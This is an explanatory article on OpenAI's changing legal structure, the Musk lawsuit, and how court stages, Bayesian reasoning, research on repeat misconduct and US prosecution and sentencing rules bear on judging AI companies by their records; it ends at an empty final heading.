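# OpenAI's Governance and Legal Record, and How Track Records Are Used to Judge AI Companies

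## What it means to judge an AI company by its record

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, is one of a small group of firms that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its governance and legal record covers the lawsuits against it, regulators' inquiries, its promises about safety and its own structure, and its treatment of critics. Observers use the track records of OpenAI and its rivals, meaning their publicly known past conduct, to predict how each company will behave next.

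Outsiders judge an AI company by its record because they can see little else. They do not attend the meetings where managers decide to release a model, or read any warnings staff may have written beforehand. Even basic business facts can be missing. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet told the public how much money it was making when it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index relies partly on a questionnaire to fill gaps in the public evidence on such things as whistleblower protection and outside testing of models. Five of the nine companies answered, including OpenAI, but their answers are self-reported.

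Public information about an AI company is uneven. The company publishes what it wants people to read, and much of the rest comes from former employees, rivals and injured customers, often during a dispute with the company.

### OpenAI's legal form

OpenAI has changed its legal form twice, and much of the dispute over its record concerns those changes. According to OpenAI's web page *Our structure*, the company began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity.

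In March 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit, whose board stayed in control.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm had become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The change removed the profit caps, and all shareholders now hold ordinary stock. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time. The board's brief dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 changed who sat on the board but not OpenAI's legal form.

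### Trust and trustworthiness

People who ask whether to trust a company often confuse trust with trustworthiness. The philosopher O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls trust "the response" and trustworthiness "what we have to judge." *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else, expecting them to do a particular thing one cares about, without counting on being able to watch or control them. A company's trustworthiness is how far people can in fact rely on it to be competent, candid and faithful to its commitments, whatever they believe about it.

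People can place great trust in someone who is not trustworthy. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, cite the financier Bernie Madoff, who conned hundreds of people out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. More trust would not have helped his clients. O'Neill concludes that the sensible aim is well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, which both depend on judging whether an institution is trustworthy in specific matters.

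Trust also depends on the observer's temperament. Mayer and colleagues hold that people differ in how ready they generally are to trust before they know anything about the other party. Two people can therefore agree on every fact in a lawsuit against OpenAI and still trust the company to different degrees.

Companies can work directly on how people respond to them. At the briefing where O'Neill spoke, James Bardrick, the head of Citi's British business, said the bank's ultimate goal was "a set of desired reputations with our key stakeholders," though he added that a bank has to earn trust and cannot demand it. Opinion polls measure whether such an effort has worked, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone ought to rely on the company.

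### Competence, candor and fidelity to commitments

Trustworthiness has parts, and scholars have divided it in different ways. Mayer and colleagues went through more than twenty earlier accounts and settled on ability, benevolence and integrity. O'Neill's list is honesty, competence and reliability. For an AI company the most useful division is close to O'Neill's:

- Competence is whether the company can do what it sets out to do, for instance find a dangerous capability in a model before releasing it.
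- Candor is whether it tells the truth to people who depend on its word, including truth that hurts it.
- Fidelity to commitments is whether it does what it said it would do once that has become expensive.

Mayer and colleagues would put both candor and fidelity under integrity, but the two are worth separating because an observer checks them differently. The observer tests candor by comparing a company's statement with the facts at the time, and fidelity by comparing its promise with what it did later. A company that openly announces it is dropping a safety pledge shows candor but not fidelity.

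The list leaves out benevolence, which in the 1995 model means goodwill toward the particular person doing the trusting, apart from any profit motive. People learn about a party's benevolence by dealing with it over time, but they can judge its integrity earlier, from third parties. Someone who knows OpenAI only through court papers and news reports therefore has little basis for a view about the company's goodwill. For Mayer and colleagues, integrity also requires that the observer find the party's principles acceptable. The same condition applies to fidelity, so a firm that consistently pursues profit at all costs does not meet it.

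In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, OpenAI does well on one part of its record and badly on others. The index ranks it first of nine companies for risk assessment, citing a broad set of tests and varied work with outside testers, though its grade was only a C+. That is mostly evidence of competence. The index also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among companies that weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own as they approached agreed danger lines, which bears on fidelity. And it names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as companies whose leaders' reassuring public messages diverge from their commercial conduct and their stance on legislation, which bears on candor. These are the judgments of an expert panel, and no court has tested them. If the panel is right, OpenAI is comparatively good at finding dangers but less dependable about stopping for them.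 Averaging the two into a single mark would hide that difference, which is the most useful finding in the assessment.

A deeper objection is that these concepts apply to people rather than companies. Mayer and colleagues built their model for one individual trusting another, and Clark (2024), in a doctoral thesis, asked how a business could be trustworthy at all. This matters when judging a company's record because the people who made a promise may have left. Of the eight members of OpenAI's nonprofit board in March 2019, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo appear on the Foundation board that the company lists under its new structure. It is unclear why a decision from 2019 should count for or against members who joined later.

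O'Neill would answer by looking at the company's culture, the shared expectations that help employees keep to a standard or fail to. Old conduct is still informative if the culture has lasted, but much less so if new leaders have really changed it. O'Neill also distinguishes cultures that only comply with the law from good ones, where people hold to wider standards and challenge each other over breaches. An observer cannot tell from a spotless court record which kind of culture a company has.

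### What a legal claim establishes at each stage

Lawsuits make up much of the public record of any large company, and headlines often don't make clear how far a claim has progressed. The stages below are those of the American federal courts, and state courts follow broadly similar ones.

A civil case begins with a complaint. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that in it the plaintiff describes an injury, says how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has jurisdiction and asks for relief. At this stage the contents are allegations, meaning claims of wrongdoing on which no court or regulator has ruled. An observer can conclude little more than that somebody was willing to make the charge formally and bear the cost of pursuing it. Internal documents quoted in a complaint are worth assessing separately, because they can be genuine even if the claim fails.

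The defendant may then ask the judge to dismiss the case. A U.S. Courts guide for journalists lists the usual arguments: the court lacks authority, the plaintiff served the papers improperly, the law recognizes no such claim, or the plaintiff cannot show a personal injury connected to the matter. When judges consider whether the law recognizes a claim, they assume that the alleged facts are true. A refusal to dismiss on that ground therefore means that the conduct would be unlawful if it happened, and a case may be dismissed even if everything happened as the plaintiff described. DC Courts defines a dismissal "with prejudice" as one after which the plaintiff can never file the suit again. A dismissal without prejudice allows another attempt.

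A case that survives usually goes on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This can be the most valuable stage for outsiders because it produces internal e-mails and sworn testimony that a company would not volunteer. But outsiders see only part of this material, since journalists have no right to attend the pretrial questioning and what the parties exchange does not automatically enter the trial record. After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when no dispute of fact requires a trial and the law clearly favors one side.

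Many cases end in settlement instead. *Settlement as Construct* (Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker, 2024) traces the popular figure of 95 percent to studies that subtracted trials from filings and counted the rest as settlements, including cases that judges had thrown out. Using machine-learning models trained on 11 million entries from federal court dockets, the paper found that the parties themselves had resolved about 57 percent of cases, in full or in part. Parties often use a settlement to drop one defendant or one claim while the rest of the suit goes on.

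A settlement is hard to interpret as evidence. It usually includes no admission of fault, according to the federal courts' glossary as reproduced in Public.Law's *Settlement*, and the terms often stay private. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more. A large payment is some evidence that the company's lawyers took the claim seriously, but it is much weaker evidence than a ruling.

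Only a ruling produces a finding, which is a decision by a court or regulator, after weighing evidence, that something did or did not happen. At a civil trial, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases. A jury that thinks a claim is 55 percent likely should find for the plaintiff, and one that thinks it is 45 percent likely should find for the company, even though the two juries disagree only slightly about what happened.

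The losing side can usually appeal, but an appeal is not a second trial. According to the appellate guide from U.S. Courts, the appeal judges hear no witnesses and take no new evidence. They look for legal errors that affected the decision, and they generally leave findings of fact alone unless these were "clearly erroneous". After a reversal, a reader has to know why the court reversed before deciding whether the original finding still has any value as evidence.

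### Winning on procedure

Justia's *Judgment on the merits* defines the term as a judgment made after evaluating the actual, underlying matters of a case. A court that rejects a suit because of a missed deadline has not done that. OpenAI's best-known courtroom victory was procedural in this sense.

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024 over OpenAI's move from nonprofit to for-profit business, seeking to remove Altman and undo the change. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the jurors rejected Musk's claims because he had sued outside the three-year time limit, and they did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). They answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls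 verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that the nine jurors reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours, and that their role was advisory, with the decision left to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who agreed with them and dismissed the case. Musk announced an appeal and insisted that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". OpenAI's lawyers had argued at trial that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete.

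The verdict was that Musk sued too late. The claim that OpenAI broke its founding promises is still an allegation. The verdict doesn't prove that OpenAI kept those promises, and winning on the deadline doesn't mean the company had no other defense.

### Who uses the record

How much the Musk verdict matters depends on who is judging OpenAI. O'Brien, writing for both investors and the general public, described it as removing an obstacle to OpenAI's stock market listing, and that is a fair reading for an investor. Investors want to predict costs such as damages, fines, or a court order that unwinds the corporate structure. Subject to the appeal, winning because of a deadline protects their money about as well as winning on the merits would. They may not need the company to be trustworthy, as long as it is predictable. Mayer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a boss who always punishes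 people for bringing bad news. Employees can predict what this boss will do, but they don't trust the boss enough to share bad news.

A job candidate needs to know what happens to employees who object, and will learn more about that from how the company treated a few former researchers than from any ruling on its charter. Business customers have narrower concerns. They want the service to work next year and the company to keep its promises about their data, so they need evidence that it is competent and keeps such promises.

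Regulators depend heavily on what a company tells them, so they most need to predict whether it will be candid when nobody is checking. For them, a single proven false statement to an authority should outweigh a long list of copyright complaints. Journalists also need to predict candor. When a spokesperson denies a story, they have to decide how much to trust the denial, often by the end of the day. The best way to judge is to check the company's earlier denials on the same subject against what later came out.

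## How past conduct changes the odds of future misconduct

When a court rules against an AI company, or a customer sues it, people must decide how much to change their view of the company. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a probability of 20 percent equals odds of 0.25 (20 divided by 80).

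The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the observer's odds that the company is untrustworthy before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the company is untrustworthy divided by its probability if the company is trustworthy. If both kinds of company would produce the evidence equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change, however bad the evidence looks.

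### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a large AI company would break a safety promise under commercial pressure. Then somebody sues the company, alleging that it has broken one. Among companies of this size, 90 percent of those that break their promises would face such a suit, as would 60 percent of those that keep them, since large companies attract lawsuits whatever they do. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises them from 0.25 to 0.375, which raises the probability from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

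A finding against a company after trial deserves more weight than a lawsuit, because courts seldom make one against a company that kept its word. Suppose 30 percent of promise-breakers and 5 percent of promise-keepers would receive such a finding. The finding is then six times as likely for a promise-breaker, which raises the probability that the company is one from 20 percent to 60 percent. That ratio already accounts for the lawsuit that led to the trial, so the observer should start from 20 percent, not from the 27 percent reached after the lawsuit.

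With these numbers, the absence of a lawsuit is stronger evidence than a lawsuit. Only 10 percent of promise-breakers would not be sued, against 40 percent of promise-keepers. That ratio of 0.25 lowers the probability that a company is a promise-breaker from 20 percent to about 6 percent. This inference holds only once enough time has passed for someone to notice a breach and go to court.

The figure of 60 percent for innocent companies reflects how size, visibility and a large number of users make a company more likely to be sued or investigated, whatever its conduct. Lawsuits are less common among little-known companies. If 30 percent of small companies that break their promises are sued, compared with 10 percent of those that keep them, a lawsuit is three times as likely against a promise-breaker. One complaint then raises the probability that a small company is breaking its promises from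 20 percent to about 43 percent. The same complaint is therefore stronger evidence against a little-known company than against one as famous as OpenAI, and comparing companies by their number of lawsuits will usually make the biggest one look worse than it is.

### Five lawsuits over one event

Now suppose five customers sue over the same alleged breach. Treating the suits as independent would mean multiplying the odds by 1.5 five times, for a combined ratio of about 7.6 and a probability of about 65 percent. That would wrongly give five untested complaints more weight than a finding after trial.

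The mistake is to treat the later suits as independent of the first. Once a complaint makes the news, other lawyers bring similar claims, whether or not the company kept its promise. A second suit is further evidence of a broken promise only if, after a first suit, companies that broke their promises are more likely to be sued again than companies that kept them. If both are equally likely to be sued again, the ratio for each later suit is 1 and the probability stays at 27 percent. The same applies to an inquiry that a regulator opens because of the headlines.

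Researchers who count corporate crimes also risk counting the same wrongdoing more than once. For *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a study of federal prosecutions of publicly traded companies, Lund and Sarin (2021) checked cases that a company had settled within a year of each other and merged any that concerned the same wrongdoing. This cut their list from 372 prosecutions to 348.

### What the records of financial advisers predict

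Nobody has enough cases to measure likelihood ratios for AI companies. Some of the best evidence on whether past misconduct predicts future misconduct comes from American finance, where disciplinary records are public and cover many people.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used the records of about 1.2 million people who were registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. The records came from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry's self-regulator, which makes advisers disclose complaints, regulatory actions, criminal cases and even bankruptcies. It sorts these disclosures into 23 categories, and the economists counted six as misconduct:

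- customer disputes that ended in a settlement
- customer disputes that ended in an award or judgment
- final regulatory actions
- final outcomes of criminal cases
- final outcomes of civil cases
- departures from an employer after allegations

The count excludes complaints that had been denied, withdrawn or not yet resolved. It is much stricter than a count of accusations, though it is not purely a count of findings because the six categories include settlements.

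About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. In any one year, 0.6 percent of all advisers received a new misconduct disclosure. For advisers with a record, the rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than for colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, which puts it at about 3 percent a year, five times the average. Because the comparison is between colleagues in the same year, the difference can't simply reflect offenders working at worse firms or through a financial crisis. Among currently registered advisers with a record, 27 percent had two or more disclosures, compared with about 2 percent expected by chance.

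The effect faded but lasted for years. One year after a misconduct disclosure, the chance of another was 11 percent. It fell to roughly 4 percent in the fifth year and 1.5 percent in the ninth, still more than double the average. A single offense might produce several disclosures over a couple of years, so Egan and colleagues treated all disclosures within one year as one event to limit double counting. They also point out that an offense reported in stages could hardly explain a raised risk nine years later.

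Advisers with a misconduct record can be five times as likely as the average adviser to offend and still be unlikely to do so in a given year. At 3 percent a year, about 97 out of 100 of them have no new disclosure in the next year. If prior offenders are 7 percent of advisers and offend at five times the average rate, they account for only about a third of new misconduct, and advisers with clean records account for the rest.

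Unproven allegations were also somewhat informative in the adviser data. Advisers with a pending customer dispute were more likely to have committed misconduct than advisers with no dispute.

A past record predicts future misconduct better when misconduct is concentrated among a few people or firms. Egan and colleagues compare misconduct by financial advisers with malpractice by doctors, which has a similar annual rate of about 1 percent. But malpractice affects more than half of American physicians at some point, so a past case is much weaker evidence about a doctor than past misconduct is about an adviser. Lawsuits against large technology companies are probably more like malpractice cases than adviser misconduct, because nearly every large company has been sued.

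### Companies that offend again

Companies are harder to track than people because they merge, sell divisions and replace staff. The results for companies are mostly similar to those of the adviser study, but the effects are smaller and there are more exceptions.

Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017), in *Profiling*, tested whether companies that break other laws are more likely to misreport their accounts later. They collected US federal enforcement data from 1994 to 2011 on product safety, antitrust and labor law, along with companies' toxic emissions, and found at least one year of noncompliance at 4,621 firms. They ranked each firm against others in its industry and averaged its ranks over five years, so that a single bad year would count for little. A firm one standard deviation above the mean on past noncompliance was 12.5 percent more likely to have to restate its accounts, 25 percent more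 likely to face enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and 11 percent more likely to face a class action.

These effects are modest. The SEC took such action in fewer than 1 percent of the firm-years in the sample, so a 25 percent increase still leaves the risk at about 1 percent a year. The index also weights minor and grave violations equally. The result is useful because the violations had nothing to do with accounting, yet a company's conduct toward its workers and the environment was some guide to its candor with investors.

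*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that tracked corporate offending for five years or more. In one of the earliest to use modern statistics, Baucus and Near (1991) followed 182 Fortune 500 companies from 1974 to 1983 and modeled when they broke the law. Their model fitted the data better when it included a company's earlier offenses. Simpson and Koper (1992) studied whether punishment kept 38 manufacturers that had faced serious antitrust charges between 1928 and 1981 from offending again. They found some signs that guilty verdicts and tougher laws did, but the results were fragile, and a firm's industry mattered much more than its experience of punishment.

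A violation can also be followed by fewer offenses. Simpson and Schell (2009) studied workplace-safety violations at 55 paper, oil and steel companies. Companies with past violations had more later ones than other companies did, but over time a given company had fewer offenses in the years after a violation. Both findings can be true because a violation can be a sign of a worse-than-average company and can also push that company to improve. An observer who only ranks companies against each other will miss the improvement.

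Only a minority of companies offend repeatedly. Lund and Sarin found that 51 of the 272 public companies US prosecutors pursued between 2001 and 2018, or 18.7 percent, were repeat offenders. One of them, HSBC, settled over money laundering in 2012, later over foreign exchange fraud, and in 2019 over helping American clients evade taxes. Kluin and colleagues describe a study of 3,385 large American companies from 1996 to 2013, in which nearly 85 percent never or almost never faced an allegation of fraud, bribery, anticompetitive conduct or environmental offenses. Only 2.9 percent faced such allegations often, and the rate declined over time even in that group.

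Differences in company size make all these counts harder to interpret. The repeat offenders in the prosecution data were much larger than the companies caught only once, and a bank with offices in dozens of countries has more chances to break the law, and more people watching it, than a regional bank. In another study in the review, companies with more facilities had more environmental violations in total but a lower rate of violation. The obvious adjustment for OpenAI would be to divide complaints by users, but dividing by products released or by revenue would also be defensible, and each could rank the AI companies differently.

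### Why misconduct repeats

Past misconduct can predict future misconduct for at least three reasons, which lead to different forecasts: the company's character hasn't changed, its incentives haven't changed, or other people have started watching it more closely.

If character causes misconduct, misconduct should appear in unrelated parts of the business and persist after any single temptation has passed. The link from safety violations to false accounts fits this, and Kedia and colleagues attribute it largely to corporate culture. They also examined chief executives who had moved between firms. The executive mattered, but the firm's own past violations still predicted misreporting after they controlled for the executive's influence, so part of the risk seems to come from the executive and part from the firm.

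Incentives can produce the same pattern without anyone having a bad character. *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall and Wagner, 1997) found that among 80 American industrial companies, those in less profitable industries had more serious environmental violations. A researcher writing on LexBlog reports that firms seem to underpay workers and break safety rules more when they are about to miss an earnings target. Good Authority, a political science site, suggested that repeat offenders in the adviser study may be dishonest by nature, or may have less incentive to behave because their reputations are already damaged.

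The incentive explanation deserves more attention for AI companies than it usually gets. The Future of Life Institute faulted four companies, including OpenAI, for retreating from their pause pledges. If the institute is right, the retreat is poor evidence for trusting one of the four over another, because the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. It is better evidence that all four face strong pressure, and it should raise the prior probability of misconduct for every company in the same race, including those that have not yet made such a pledge.

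Closer scrutiny is the least damning explanation. Inspectors who find a serious violation come back to check whether the company has fixed it, and they may find others. Kluin and colleagues warn that counts of offenses therefore partly measure what regulators do. Journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers probably also look more closely at a company already in the news.

Closer scrutiny doesn't seem to fully explain repeat offenses, though. Lund and Sarin found that repeat offenders were no more likely than one-time offenders to have had a monitor or regular audits imposed on them after their first case. This rules out only formal supervision as an explanation. In the adviser data, about half of the misconduct disclosures came from disputes that customers won or settled. Many customers don't know that disciplinary records exist, so extra vigilance is unlikely to explain their complaints.

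An observer can sometimes tell the explanations apart by asking what would stop the misconduct. New management should help if character is the cause, but should do little if the cause is commercial pressure that hasn't changed. If the company looks worse because it gets more scrutiny, its rivals would look just as bad if anyone examined them as closely.

### Choosing companies to compare

The worked example used an invented prior. In practice, the prior should come from a base rate, which is how often a kind of conduct occurs among comparable companies. These companies are called the reference class, and which ones belong in OpenAI's is debatable.

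OpenAI could count as a startup because it began in 2015 and grew very fast. In a British study of 2,952 companies, included in a review by Kluin and colleagues, firms that were newer when they first broke environmental law were more likely to do so again. OpenAI could also count as a platform giant because it has a vast number of users and a large legal department. Or it could be compared to a drug maker because it tests its own products for dangers that customers can't check. Kedia and colleagues note that Pfizer pleaded guilty in 2009 to illegally marketing a drug, its fourth such settlement with the US Department of Justice in ten years. But drug makers need a regulator's approval before they can sell a drug, which changes both the temptations and the chance of getting caught.

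Published base rates vary with what researchers count. Fortune (1980) found that 11 percent of 1,043 major corporations had committed at least one serious offense since 1970, counting only five crimes, among them bribery and tax evasion. Today's General Counsel's *How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (2021) counted 13 repeat offenders among 240 companies that American authorities had pursued over foreign bribery. That is a repeat rate of about 5 percent, compared with the 18.7 percent for federal prosecutions in general. None of these figures measures how often companies break safety promises, and breaking such a promise isn't necessarily illegal.

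The choice of reference class greatly affects the result. In the example, the finding after trial has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises a prior of 5 percent to 24 percent, 20 percent to 60 percent, and 50 percent to 86 percent. Two people can therefore agree on the strength of the evidence and still disagree about the company, because one compares it to research laboratories and the other to tobacco firms. It is better to run the calculation with several reference classes and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the decision depends more on the choice of class than on the company's record.

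The most natural reference class would be other frontier AI companies, but there are too few of them to estimate a rate precisely. The Future of Life Institute graded nine. If, hypothetically, two of the nine had broken a major safety promise, the observed rate would be 22 percent, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 60 percent. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the companies as independent. They compete for the same staff and customers, and when one drops a commitment, the others have a reason to follow.

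### Old records and short clean ones

Past misconduct also becomes less predictive with time. Financial advisers' risk of new misconduct fell by more than four-fifths between the first year after misconduct and the ninth. Prosecutors have official rules for discounting old misconduct, but an outside observer has to judge how much the company has changed. Kluin and colleagues report that in a study of 43 manufacturers, a change of chief executive was followed by less offending. Most of OpenAI's 2019 board has left, but Sam Altman still runs the company. If the risk of misconduct depends partly on the leader and partly on the firm, the board's turnover is a reason to discount older conduct somewhat, but not to disregard it.

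A good record can also become obsolete when a company's incentives change. Kedia and colleagues cite an argument from earlier research that, after the credit rating firm Moody's listed on the stock market, its culture shifted from valuing accurate ratings to pursuing market share and profit. OpenAI has removed the caps on its investors' profits and filed to go public. Promises it kept before those changes are weaker evidence of what it will do after them. The same would be true of any rival that went public.

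A clean record is often too short to prove much. Suppose a company has released 20 models without a serious safety failure. A company whose true failure rate was 14 percent per release would still have about a 5 percent chance of releasing all 20 without one (0.86 to the 20th power is about 0.05). So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 14 percent, or one release in seven. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 clean releases, and lowering it to 1 percent would take 299. No AI company is likely to make that many major releases before its staff, technology and incentives have changed completely.

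The 14 percent figure also holds only if outsiders would notice every failure and each release was an equally hard test. Neither is likely, because some failures stay inside the company and many releases never force it to choose between safety and a launch date. Twenty launches whose safety tests found no problems are weak evidence of what managers would do if a test failed a week before a rival's release.

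## How prosecutors, courts and government buyers weigh a company's past

In the United States, prosecutors, judges and government purchasing officers follow written rules when deciding how much a company's past should count against it. These rules were developed over decades of dealing with banks, drug makers and defense contractors. They weren't written for AI companies and fit them badly in places, but anyone judging OpenAI or its rivals can still use much of them.

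### The Justice Department's rules

Federal prosecutors who find a crime at a company can charge the company, decline to charge it, or make a deal. The deal can be a non-prosecution agreement, in which they file no charges as long as the company meets certain conditions, or a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file charges but put them on hold. The U.S. Department of Justice's standing instructions, *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, list the company's history of misconduct as one of eleven factors that guide the choice.

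In September 2022 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, explained how to weigh that history in a memorandum, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (2022). The problem comes up often, since 10 to 20 percent of corporate resolutions involve repeat offenders, according to WilmerHale's *The Corporate Crime Advisory Group Has Spoken* (2022). Monaco told prosecutors that past offenses are not all equally relevant:

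- The most weight goes to recent US criminal resolutions and to misconduct involving the same personnel or management.
- Criminal resolutions count for less if they came more than ten years before the conduct now under investigation. For civil and regulatory resolutions the limit is five years.
- Cases involving a corporate relative count for less if it has separate managers and compliance staff.
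- An acquired company's misconduct counts for less if the buyer has fixed the cause and brought the business into an effective compliance program.

The time limits are only presumptions, and repeated misconduct can still count after they have passed. Monaco justified them by saying that old conduct may reveal little about a company's present culture and appetite for risk. The limits are round numbers, and five years may be too short. The financial advisers Egan and colleagues studied still had a much higher than average risk of new misconduct five years after an earlier case, though companies may change faster than individuals.

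The department uses "resolution" to mean guilty pleas, civil consent decrees and both kinds of agreement described above, as well as findings. Prosecutors therefore count settlements, but they look at the penalty and any facts the company admitted. A settlement with a signed statement of facts is much better evidence than a payment with no admission.

Monaco wanted prosecutors to compare a heavily regulated company's record with those of similar companies in its industry. Examiners visit a bank all year, so they find violations that would go unnoticed at a furniture maker. Prosecutors also consider whether the old and new misconduct share a root cause, and what the company did about that cause, such as disciplining employees, recovering pay or replacing managers.

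Under the standing instructions, prosecution is also especially appropriate when a company continued its conduct after a warning or a noncriminal penalty. A regulator's letter can therefore make later conduct look much worse, even if the letter itself established nothing.

Some of these weights serve the department's own purposes, and an outside observer shouldn't copy them. Prosecutors give more weight to US criminal resolutions than to foreign ones, but a European regulator's finding can be just as informative about a company if the regulator examined the evidence carefully. Prosecutors also give credit for self-reporting, partly to encourage other companies to confess. An observer can still count a voluntary confession as evidence of candor, particularly if the misconduct would otherwise have stayed hidden.

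### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The department has since changed how it rewards companies that report their own misconduct, but it left its older instructions on weighing a company's history in force, as Jones, Samie and Slaughter, lawyers at Robins Kaplan, point out.

In May 2025 the Criminal Division of the U.S. Department of Justice issued a new version of its *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*. The division committed not to prosecute a company that reported its own misconduct, cooperated fully and corrected the problems, unless there were aggravating circumstances. One such circumstance was a criminal adjudication or resolution within the last five years for similar misconduct by the same entity.

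In March 2026 the department extended the policy to all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust ones, and it loosened that condition. According to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the clause now covers a criminal resolution "either within the last five years or otherwise based on similar misconduct." Read literally, the clause lets prosecutors count either a similar offense from twelve years ago or an unrelated one from last year against a company.

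Law firms disagree about how much this matters. DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide corporate enforcement policy* (2026) calls the language "slightly modified," while Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026) suggests that being a repeat offender may now carry more weight. Prosecutors can still decline to charge a repeat offender. If the company has cooperated and repaired the damage, they can also offer it a non-prosecution agreement with a fine 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the sentencing range.

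The Justice Department issued further instructions for fraud cases in the fall of 2026. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reports that prosecutors in a new Fraud Division should follow the department's broader policies. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that they must also give "great weight" to a new list of factors. The examples Law360 gives, such as threats to national security, concern the type of case and not the company's past.

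### How a record raises a fine

When a company is convicted, the judge calculates its fine with the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025). The judge sets a base fine according to the seriousness of the offense and the money involved, then multiplies it by an amount that depends on the company's "culpability score." Every company starts with 5 points, as in the Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010).

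A company gets 1 more point if it committed any part of the new offense less than ten years after a criminal adjudication for similar misconduct, or 2 more if the gap is less than five years. Civil or administrative adjudications have the same effect, but only if they cover at least two separate instances of similar misconduct. The bar is probably higher for these because civil cases require less proof and a closely regulated business can easily commit a single violation. "Similar" refers to the nature of the conduct, so an old Medicare fraud counts against a company that later commits a different kind of fraud.

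If the base fine is $10 million, a company with 5 points faces a range of $10 million to $20 million. Two extra points for a recent record raise the range by 40 percent, to $14 million to $28 million. Judges can also set the fine higher or lower within the range to distinguish a company with one previous conviction from a company with several, according to commentary that Justia reproduces.

The guidelines take a company's past into account but give more weight to who took part in the current offense and how the company responded. In a company with at least 5,000 employees, the involvement of a senior leader adds 5 points, which doubles the original range. Prompt self-reporting, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility together take off 5 points, which would cut the original range to between $500,000 and $2 million.

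### What a jury may hear about the past

Prosecutors and sentencing judges use a company's history mainly to decide how to treat it. American law restricts the use of that history much more at trial, where the judge or jury must decide whether the company did what the other side alleges. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence of another crime, wrong or act if it is offered to show that a person has a bad character and therefore probably acted badly this time. Courts generally apply the rule to companies as well as people, in both civil and criminal cases.

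In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the rule excludes character evidence because it is said to "weigh too much with the jury," not because character is irrelevant. Jurors may overestimate how strongly an old offense predicts a new one, or want to punish the defendant for the old offense even if they doubt the new charge.

Rule 404 allows the same evidence for other purposes, including to show knowledge, intent or the absence of a mistake. Suppose a family alleges that a chatbot gave their child dangerous instructions. Their lawyers could offer five earlier incidents to show that the company knew of the danger before the child used the product, but not to argue that the company is careless by nature. The judge would consider how similar the incidents were, and could still exclude them if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed their value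 as evidence. Earlier acts need not have led to a ruling. *Huddleston v. United States* (1988) requires only that a jury could reasonably conclude that they happened.

This distinction can be hard to maintain with companies. A company's knowledge exists only in its staff and files, so lawyers prove it with complaint logs, internal e-mails and earlier cases. Jurors who hear this evidence may also conclude that the company is bad, even if the judge instructs them not to.

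Unlike a juror, someone deciding whether to rely on OpenAI is trying to predict its conduct from its past conduct. The worry behind the rule still applies, though, because an observer who already distrusts a company will find new allegations against it easier to believe. If they accept an allegation because it fits the company's record, and then add it to that record, they have counted the old misconduct twice. It is safer to judge each new allegation on its own evidence first.

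### Past performance and present responsibility

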